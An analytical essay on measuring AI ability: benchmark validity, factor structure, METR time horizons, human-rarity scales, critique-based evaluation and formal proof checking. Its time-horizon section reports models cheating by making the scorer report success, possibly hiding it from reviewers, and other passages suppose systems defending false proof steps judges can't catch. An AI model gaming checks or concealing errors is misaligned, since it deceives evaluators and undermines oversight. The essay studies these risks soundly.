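Measured success rates contain random error, so this check needs many repeated attempts, which are possible with AI models. Passing the check would make it more plausible that the ability is a quantity, but couldn't prove it. Michell's objection casts doubt on claims about amounts, such as that AI improved twice as much this year as last year, but not on rankings.

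### Equal totals, different abilities

A comparison between people and machines also requires *measurement invariance*. For a question i, an ability level θ and a group g, this means that

P(correct on i | θ, g) = P(correct on i | θ)

On every question in the test, a person and a machine with the same ability should be equally likely to answer correctly.

Suppose a reasoning test has 20 puzzles published years ago and 20 new ones of the same kind. A person reasons through each puzzle and has a 60% chance of solving it. A model reasons poorly but has memorised most of the published solutions, so it has a 95% chance of solving each old puzzle and a 25% chance of solving each new one.

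| | Published puzzles solved | New puzzles solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 24 |
| Model | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 24 |

The person and the AI model solve the same number of puzzles, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability estimate. But the published and new puzzles are equally hard for the person, while the published ones are about four units easier for the AI model, so no single set of difficulties fits both. The comparison also depends on the mix of puzzles. With 30 published and 10 new puzzles, the AI model would be expected to solve 31 and the person 24. With 10 published and 30 new ones, the AI model would be expected to solve only 17 and the person still 24.

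Researchers can find questions that favour either people or models by comparing the answers of many people and many models with similar total scores. This method can't detect an advantage that is the same on every question. If a model had memorised part of every solution, all the questions might become easier for it by the same amount, and its scores would look exactly like those of a better reasoner. To rule this out, researchers need some questions that they have independent reasons to think are fair to both groups.

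The check does not work on questions that nobody can answer, because there is no human success rate to compare with the machine's. For such questions, researchers can only assume that the invariance they found on easier questions holds there too, or test whether it holds between different kinds of AI system.

### Fitting abilities to many scores

Researchers who want to know how many abilities lie behind a set of tests often use *factor analysis*. Kearns writes the basic model as

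x = Lf + e

where x is a list of one model's scores, f is a shorter list of its unobserved abilities, or *factors*, and e is the error specific to each test. L contains the *loadings*, which show how strongly each test depends on each factor. If two tests share only one factor and have standardised loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Software works in the other direction, and looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among all the tests.

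If two mathematics benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If scores on all three tests correlate equally, the results give no reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI system a single number. The index uses the kind of ability–difficulty model that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks. Like factor analysis with one factor, it summarises what the benchmarks have in common and leaves out each system's particular strengths and weaknesses.

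On a scale like this, even the size of the gaps between systems depends on a choice. Suppose three systems have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, so that progress looks steady. If we replace each ability and difficulty by e raised to that power, the abilities become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and progress appears to accelerate. The formula for the chance of success then becomes

P(success) = ability / (ability + difficulty)

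which gives exactly the same predictions for every question. The scores therefore can't tell us which scale shows the true amounts of ability, if there are any. A faster rise on such an index can still be a real change in the pattern of results. It shows that systems are gaining more in the odds of success per year, which is a narrower claim than that they are gaining more ability.

### Do machines have the human structure?

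People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this tendency *g*, for general intelligence. AI systems show the same tendency. Kearns describes a study in which Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 language models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They identified three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but these factors fit the data less well than the usual standard requires, as they expected with so few language models.

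Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested more directly whether AI models' abilities are structured like human ones. Kearns reports that they started with 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates until 591 were left, and assigned benchmark tasks to abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They couldn't get an acceptable fit with these divisions. Instead, they found one factor that affected every task and accounted for about 66% of the variation in results, and another that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. So the models had something like *g*, but their other abilities didn't divide up as human ones do. This difference could also be because the benchmark makers hadn't designed their tasks to separate those abilities.

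### How much of the factor is size?

Kearns suspected that the common factor largely reflected the models' size, meaning their number of parameters, or adjustable numbers. The thesis uses results from 4,395 models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking objects as people swap them.

A standard five-factor analysis attributed 72% of the shared variation to one factor. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences the abilities and the scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Its largest factor accounted for 41% of the shared variation, and the next two for 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion that disappears when the analysis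 takes size into account.

The results don't quite support this, because the structured model introduced size and the curve together. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve alone seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The new factors are also related to size, which accounts for 38% to 55% of the differences on each of the three largest.

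Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that the scores contain a good deal of information about the models besides their size. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of results on the missing task to predict the strongest 20%. This resembles measuring unusually strong systems, because the predictions must go above the range of the data. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The difference between the structured model and the existing method wasn't statistically significant, but predictions from size alone were worse than the structured model's on all 19 tasks.

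The sample has limits too. The 4,576 models on the original leaderboard had only 64 distinct architectures, so many results probably came from closely related models. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, and its creators said its benchmarks no longer covered the reasoning and independent action emerging in newer models.

### What the common factor might be

The common factor could be an ability that helps with many tasks, as people often suppose *g* to be. But shared training could produce the same correlations without any such ability. Imagine that counting objects and detecting sarcasm depend on separate parts of every model. If small models score about 30% on both tasks and large ones about 80%, the scores will still correlate strongly across models.

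If size were the only cause, the correlations should disappear among models of the same size. Kearns found that the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for size. The remaining correlation doesn't have to come from an ability, because models of equal size may differ in the amount and quality of their training data, which would also raise or lower many scores together.

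The choice of tests also affects the results. In Kearns's standard analysis, 15 of the 19 tasks loaded most heavily on the dominant factor, and the other four on the next factor. If the analysis had included 15 tasks like those four and only four of the rest, the order of the two factors might well have been reversed. All 19 tasks used multiple-choice questions in text, so skill with that format could contribute to every score.

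These explanations can all be partly true. More training might create a general ability, as schooling might in people. But a common factor describes differences between the systems in a sample, and can't by itself show what happens inside any one of them. Testing a thousand identical copies of a model would reveal no common factor, because their abilities wouldn't vary, but each copy would still have those abilities. To find a common cause within a system, researchers would have to intervene, for example by training a model on one task to see which others improve, or by disabling part of its network to see which scores fall together. Until they do, it is safer to use the common factor as a summary that helps predict scores than to call it general intelligence.

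### What benchmark makers leave unstated

Many benchmark makers don't say enough about their construct for anyone to begin this work. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that more than half had contested or missing definitions, and slightly under half reported neither an argument nor evidence for their validity. Branford and Kraft conclude that this makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far by Borsboom's definition, under which a test can be valid even if nobody has reported evidence for it. But readers of those benchmarks have little reason to trust the scores as measures of anything general.

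*Theory Trace Card* (2026) suggests that people who make tests of social abilities fill in a short form stating how they define the ability, which parts of it the test uses, and what people can and can't infer from the results. This wouldn't require everyone to agree on a theory.

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that benchmarks can change what people mean by an ability. Every benchmark contains assumptions about what the ability is, and developers then build systems to do well on the benchmark. In Kalaitzidis's account, "reasoning" eventually means whatever reasoning benchmarks detect, so researchers see no gap between the score and the ability. This goes beyond Goodhart's law, which warns that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it but assumes that what they wanted to measure stays the same.

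Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously from experience. They suggest counting how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language, then comparing the results with people's. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match the human figures without learning from continuous feedback, which he considers part of the claim that it learns autonomously. He would interrupt the feedback to see whether the system still adapted.

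Kalaitzidis proposes a good test of how a system learns, but his general standard is too strict for measuring what systems can do. Under that standard, a benchmark is invalid if a system without the intended mechanism can pass it. If "playing chess well" meant thinking as a grandmaster does, then winning games wouldn't be a valid test of it. Kalaitzidis restricts his method to claims about mechanisms, and he offers no experiments. He says people should reject the method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well.

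The problem is more serious for abilities that nobody has thought of. People write tests for abilities they already have some idea of, so a system could have an ability that none of those tests measures. Poplin and colleagues could measure how well a network recognises a patient's sex from a retinal photograph without understanding how it does so, but they first had to think of testing for that ability.

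### Do human constructs fit machines?

Kearns argues that researchers shouldn't simply apply theories of human abilities to language models. We can learn a lot about a person from a test with a few questions because human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. Someone who solves olympiad problems can almost certainly do ordinary arithmetic and remember what happened yesterday. The 33 authors' jagged profile suggests that machines combine abilities differently, so we may learn much less about them from the same questions.

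One response is to choose constructs that fit machines. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) suggest measuring tendencies such as how readily a system gives in to a user who is confident but wrong. They think this can reveal patterns of behaviour without implying that the system has a humanlike mind. Researchers can also use factor analysis to look for abilities in the models' own results, as Kearns does, but they must still choose the tests and interpret the factors.

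Constructs made only for machines can't support a claim that a machine is better than people at something, because that comparison needs a property that both can have. People and machines can have the same property through different processes. A crane can lift more than any weightlifter, and we can compare them in kilograms even though a crane has no muscles. In the same way, we can compare how many mathematics problems people and models solve without assuming that they think alike.

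The difficulty comes when a word for a human mental process replaces a description of the task. In a common test of short-term memory, people repeat a string of digits they have just heard, and most adults manage about seven. A language model can repeat hundreds. It is better at repeating digits, but this doesn't show that it has a better short-term memory, because the digits are still in its input and it can go back to them, as a person could with a written list.

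## Human time and human rarity as units of AI ability

We can compare people and machines at repeating digits by counting how many digits each can repeat. Most work has no such simple count, so evaluators use units based on human performance. One is the time skilled people need to do a task, and another is how few people can do it.

### Reading a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, expresses their ability in human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

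METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(P(success) / P(failure)) = α − β × log₂(human time)

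This is another ability–difficulty model. The system's ability is α, and a task's difficulty rises by β whenever the human time doubles. Suppose that a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with time in minutes:

| Human time | log₂(human time) | α − β × log₂(human time) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −0.6 | 35% |
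| 512 minutes | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |

The model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only about 26 minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time gives some indication of how hard such tasks are for AI on average, but much less of how hard any one of them is.

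### How good are the human times?

METR had no usable human time for 29% of its 228 tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. METR thinks its times are probably too long because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day.

Leaving out failed attempts pushes the times in the other direction, because if only the quickest people finish a hard task, its recorded time will be too short. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37.

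The estimated rate of progress varied much less. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but didn't have the data to check.

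Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal jumps in human time are equal jumps in ability. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI varies with human time, and found that it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The degrees on the water thermometer were unequal in the same way.

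A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, and a program can mark them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve through those two figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, whereas METR had already estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for one model in May.

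Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. This is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any 16-hour job. But Naam's figure and METR's come from different models, tasks and standards of success, so they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than scored by a program. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and found similar growth but different horizons.

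### Where the tasks run out

METR warns that the tasks behind its chart cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The last model on the chart is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

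Five tasks are too few to estimate a horizon precisely. If the estimate used only those five, and the curve had the same slope as in the example above, solving four instead of three would roughly triple the horizon. The real fit uses all the tasks, but short ones add little information about a model that almost always solves them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that evaluators need tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated.

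Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours. At a little over $300 an hour for specialists and the staff who organise them, that costs about $1 million. If horizons double every four months, tasks have to become eight times as long each year to keep up. The same exercise would cost $8 million after one year and $64 million after two. After the first year, each attempt would also take more than six working weeks, and new models might exceed the test's range before anyone had finished making it.

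Spending more money can extend the scale only so far. A working life is about 80,000 hours, and nobody can time one person on a task longer than that. That limit is a little over 12 doublings from 16 hours, or about four years away at the same pace. A task that nobody can complete has no human time, even if a machine might finish it quickly.

METR has since added tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's update of November 2026. Estimating how long a task would take people takes less work than timing them, but experts can misjudge difficulty, as GPQA-Diamond's question writers apparently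 did.

For the update, METR also tested judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. They are probably right, since they design evaluations for a living. If a model became better at this than the staff, their verdicts could become as unreliable as a grandmaster's grades for stronger chess engines.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats if it gets the scoring program to report success without doing the task as intended, for example by finding a file that contains the answer. Counting such attempts as successes rather than failures raises the horizon.

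The two higher figures are beyond the point where METR trusts its scale. They are also longer than the longest task, which takes people about 30 hours, so they depend on the curve keeping its shape where there is no data, much as Wedgwood's furnace temperatures did. The disagreement is about what the scale is supposed to measure as well as about extrapolation.

If a test is meant to measure the ability to do software work, copying an answer shouldn't count as success. But copying doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because it may have been able to do the task honestly. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

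If the construct is the ability to get a program to report success by any means, cheating should count, but then the human times are wrong, because they come from people who did not cheat. Suppose people took eight hours to write a piece of software but could have copied the answer in ten minutes. A model that copies the answer has done a ten-minute task and should not be credited with an eight-hour one.

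The measurement also depends on people's ability to detect cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review. If a model cheats in a way none of them recognises, the attempt counts as a legitimate success. A model that could hide its cheating better than people could detect it might therefore get a very long time horizon without being able to do the tasks.

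### Measuring difficulty by rarity

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want human-referenced scales for many abilities, with everyone in the world as the reference group. If p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task, then

level = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Romero and colleagues use separate scales for 18 kinds of demand, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences.

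Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started with results from two international school assessments (PISA and TIMSS), a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, a British health study, and 401 questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States had attempted. In one PISA question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his pace, and 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right. They then used language models to estimate what share of all living people would answer each question correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness. If the estimate were 8%, the question would be at level 1.1.

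Romero and colleagues tested such estimates on questions whose overall success rates they already knew. They told five language models how one subgroup, such as women or younger people, had done on a question, and asked for the success rate of everyone who had attempted it. On ICAR, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for using the subgroup's rate unchanged. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, while the subgroups' own rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models seem to have made the ordering of questions by difficulty worse.

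Predicting the result for everyone in a study is also easier than predicting the result for everyone in the world, and about three-quarters of the people in the original ICAR sample lived in the United States. Small errors also matter much more for rare abilities. An estimate that is three percentage points too high lowers a task's level by less than 0.03 if half of all people can do it, but from 3 to 1.5 if one person in a thousand can. The good results on ICAR are therefore little evidence of accuracy at the top of the scale, where we would most want to place very capable systems.

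Romero and colleagues also found that one base didn't suit every ability. They compared the estimated success rates with levels that a language model had assigned to each question using written descriptions. With a base of 10, each step up should make success ten times rarer. Instead, each step made success about 32 times rarer for "volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs to read and complete the task, about 5 times rarer for knowledge, and hardly any rarer for comprehension. Five steps would make success 34 million times rarer for volume and about 3,500 times rarer for knowledge, so without a correction, "level 5" would mean very different things on the two scales.

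Even with perfect data, rarity isn't the same as difficulty. About 1.1 million people speak Estonian, which puts chatting in Estonian at about level 3.9, but small children in Estonia do it every day. Most people can't because they never had a reason to learn. Separating knowledge from reasoning helps, but practice affects scores on reasoning tests too.

The rarity scale has a definite end. With about 8 billion people in the world, the smallest share above zero is one in 8 billion, which gives

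−log₁₀(1 / 8,000,000,000) ≈ 9.9

At this level, exactly one living person can do the task. If that person dies, p becomes zero and the task no longer has a level, although neither the task nor any AI system that can do it has changed. Changing the base only changes the number at the top of the scale, to about 6.6 for a base of 32 or 14 for a base of 5.1. The scale has no level for a problem that is too hard for every living person, whether slightly or vastly.

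### A human unit or a human range

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is deliberately limited to games that people can solve. The games are turn-based and unfamiliar, and players aren't told the rules or the goal. This limit is useful while AI systems do badly, because a failure shows that a system can't yet do something people can.

If two systems both came close to a perfect score, that would be good evidence that they can learn games of this kind about as well as people can. It wouldn't show which was better, or whether either could learn a game that no person can. Counting moves could extend the range a little, since a system that finishes in 40 moves has done better than people who need 80. But every game has a shortest solution, which limits how much improvement a move count can measure. A scoring rule that gives full marks for matching people would also hide the difference between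 40 moves and 80.

Romero and colleagues compare their approach to horsepower, a unit James Watt took from horses. One horsepower is enough to raise 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, so engineers can test a 10,000-horsepower engine with weights, a ruler and a clock instead of 10,000 horses.

Human time and human rarity both depend on people who can do the task. Timing a 500-hour task requires someone to spend 500 hours on it, and a task is at level 9 only if about eight people in the world can do it. If no living person can solve the 30 hard problems in the case of Systems A and B, those problems have neither a human time nor a level, even though B solves 15 more of them than A.

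Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests how to keep human time as the unit of AI ability beyond the range of measured human times. Their method can be split into two steps. The first uses data on which AI systems solve which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each system's ability. The second converts difficulty into human time. When they rescaled the abilities and skipped the conversion, the results were almost identical to the horizons from METR's usual method. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a scale of AI ability labeled in hours than to a measurement of human time.

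If so, evaluators could extend the scale beyond the tasks that people have timed and stop labeling it in hours. Chess engines' ratings already extend beyond the best human player's in this way.

Horsepower works as a unit because horses and engines do the same physical work. Similarly, human time works for METR's software tasks because tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI. But Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found only a weak relation between human time and difficulty for AI in video understanding and across a broad range of economically useful tasks. In those areas, a time horizon could be misleading even for tasks that take people ten minutes.

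However, evaluators can fix that by choosing another unit or reporting the ability estimate itself. The human range is the more serious limit, because neither change raises the ceiling of a test that contains only tasks people can do. To measure ability beyond that range, evaluators need tasks that people can't do but that someone or something can still mark. They also need a way to measure the difficulty of those tasks, for example in bits, without counting or timing the people who succeed.

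## Mathematics too long for people to check in full

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, whoever wrote it, so mathematics looks like a good source of tasks that people can't do but can still mark. But even experts make many mistakes when they write very hard problems and work out the answers. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, originally had 350 problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and some take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised a thorough human review and released a corrected version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of problems had errors. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

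Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. We would expect this if the mistakes affected all the models about equally, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the answer key is right. Suppose two models solve 90% and 60% of the problems, but a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong. If the wrong answers are spread evenly, the models score 72% and 48%. The better model still comes first, but both scores are too low, and the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 24.

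It is also unclear how many errors the review missed. If the AI flagged problems by comparing its own answers with the key, it would have overlooked any where it made the same mistake as the problem's author.

### Marking answers without a key

Deciding whether an alleged error is real is usually much easier than writing a correct answer key. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Samuele Marro and colleagues use this difference to build an evaluation method called *Critique-Resilient Benchmarking*. Models write questions, answer them and look for errors in each other's answers, while people decide only whether a particular alleged error is real.

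The method depends on *witnesses of incorrectness*, which prove an answer wrong and which a judge can check by reading only a small part of the answer. Suppose a 200-page proof relies on a lemma, or intermediate result, that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The lemma holds for n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who can't follow the rest of the proof can check this counterexample in a minute and know that the proof fails as written. A witness can also be a mistake in one line of algebra, a test that a program fails, or a contradiction between two statements in the same answer.

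The procedure has six steps:

1. One model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and the answer. One confirmed fault is enough to discard the question.
3. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, the question's author wins.
4. Otherwise, the author either accepts the answer or alleges a specific error and supplies a witness.
5. The two models can debate the allegation, with up to five turns each.
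6. The remaining models vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands, and people decide the other cases.

An answer is *critique-resilient* if no critic produces a valid witness against it within the effort limits. The author can also win by showing that the answer is too obscure to check, for example because it asserts a major step without justification. The scores therefore reward clear writing as well as correct mathematics.

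Marro and colleagues turn the results into scores with a statistical model that estimates both ability and difficulty, so nobody has to label the questions by difficulty. But when an answer goes unrefuted, either the question was easy or the model that wrote the question missed an error, and the result alone can't show which. They therefore give each AI model one score for answering and another that combines writing hard questions with finding errors.

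### What the experiment showed

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352, and the other seven attempted every question. This gave 2,464 attempts, 1,897 of them at valid questions. The models that wrote the questions reported errors in a little over 600 answers. Panels of models unanimously upheld 566 of these reports and unanimously rejected 10, which left 44 for people to judge.

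The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They spent about 90 hours on the work. If that includes time spent on the 125 claims they judged in preliminary experiments and for rejected questions, they averaged about half an hour per claim.

The models' answering scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their results in three mathematics competitions. Four of the models scored above 80% in every competition, and the other four scored below 30%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. So the experiment shows that the method can separate strong models from weak ones, but provides little evidence that it can rank the strong ones, which is what evaluators would need it to do.

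The scores did predict results on new questions. When Marro and colleagues fitted the model to some of the questions, it correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome.

### Are weak models a fair substitute for people?

Nobody can yet test how well people judge systems far more capable than they are, so Marro and colleagues tested weak models as judges of strong ones. They replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn, and the new rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher with the original ones. However, people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results (2.3%), so replacing them could hardly have changed the rankings.

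In a more informative comparison, GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's own answers to be correct but agreed with 95% of its verdicts on other models' answers. This suggests that a model can find errors in answers it couldn't have written. However, the 95% appears to cover only answers that GPT-3.5 marked as wrong. The paper also reports an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ignores correctly accepted answers, and the score is what we would expect if the 95% included no such answers. If so, the 95% shows that GPT-3.5 was usually right when it reported an error, but not how many errors it missed.

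The task was also easier than judging a superhuman system would be. The paper's sample questions resemble university exercises, such as finding the singular points of a curve, and a specialist could check a complete answer. GPT-3.5 couldn't solve most of the problems, but it had probably seen the relevant definitions in its training data. Someone judging a superhuman proof may not understand the ideas involved in an alleged error.

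The models in the experiment could also admit their mistakes. In one example, a model confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, then conceded the error in the debate. The judges had instructions to treat a concession as confirmation of the error, but GPT-3.5 still voted for the defender, even though its written explanation called the criticism valid. A system aiming to win might instead defend a false step with an argument whose flaw the judges couldn't find. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that models could learn to make errors that judges can't detect.

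Weak models are therefore a fair substitute in one respect. They show that a judge doesn't always need to be able to solve the problem, but not how far ahead of its judges a system can be before the method fails.

### Answers that survive

Marro and colleagues accept that surviving criticism doesn't make an answer correct. If critics find half of the errors that Systems A and B each make on the 30 hard problems, the expected scores are 90 and 97.5 instead of 80 and 95. B still leads, but by half as much. The ranking could reverse if A's errors were much harder to find than B's.

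Some wrong answers survived in the experiment. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and judged 160 pairs, or 4.2%, to be incompatible. At least one answer in each incompatible pair must be wrong, as in the consistency checks on chess engines. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from two of the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. That is plausible, but answers from two strong models would also be compatible if both models made the same mistake.

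Human experts can miss errors too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after experts commented, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but that one it had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

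Some wrong answers cannot be refuted with a short piece of evidence. One whole-number solution to an equation is enough to refute the claim that it has none. But if a system falsely claims that a solution exists, without giving one, no number of failed attempts to find one will refute the claim. If the system offered a proof, critics could still look for a faulty step. They would have more trouble with a business strategy or an ethical argument, where even a good objection may not prove that the answer is wrong.

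### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proof checking can provide the positive evidence that survival can't. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The proof can be far too long for anyone to read. Lean lets a writer leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", so people also have to check that the finished proof contains no such gaps and adds no axioms. If the proof passes these checks, the formal theorem is true, provided the axioms are consistent and the checking program works properly.

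People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. A translator could accidentally give a theorem conditions that nothing satisfies, and the computer would accept a proof of it even though the theorem would have no content. For example, the statement "every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because no such primes exist.

Reading a theorem's statement usually takes much less work than reading its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems in mathematics and computer science, with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs that, according to Quartz (2026), contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader can check the translation into Lean by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to check the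 definitions those statements use, which can be long in advanced subjects.

A proof checker verifies a formal proof regardless of who wrote it, so people have to trust only the checker, the statement and its definitions. Marro and colleagues therefore seem wrong to object that using AI to write formal proofs only moves the problem, because people would then have to verify those proofs or trust the AI. Their other objections are stronger. Many tasks have no precise specification, and translating a proof into formal language can take more work than finding it. Translation may be getting easier, though. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI says that its model spent about 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 hours on formalisation and verification.

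### The right theorem and the written proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that the speed of the fluid becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model had constructed a case in which they do.

Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's model solved the official problem but not the one most experts cared about. The official wording, from 2000, includes an option that allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and the model's solution uses a very contrived force. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's approach can't work without one. A perfect translation of the official wording into Lean would not have prevented this, because the wording was broader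 than most mathematicians had in mind.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as verification of the original argument would have been misled.

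Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For one estimate, the paper needs control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and therefore proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

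A valid formal proof from a system is enough to show that it can prove a theorem, even if the formal proof differs from the written one. But evaluators who want to know whether the system can write correct mathematics for people have to check the written proof too.

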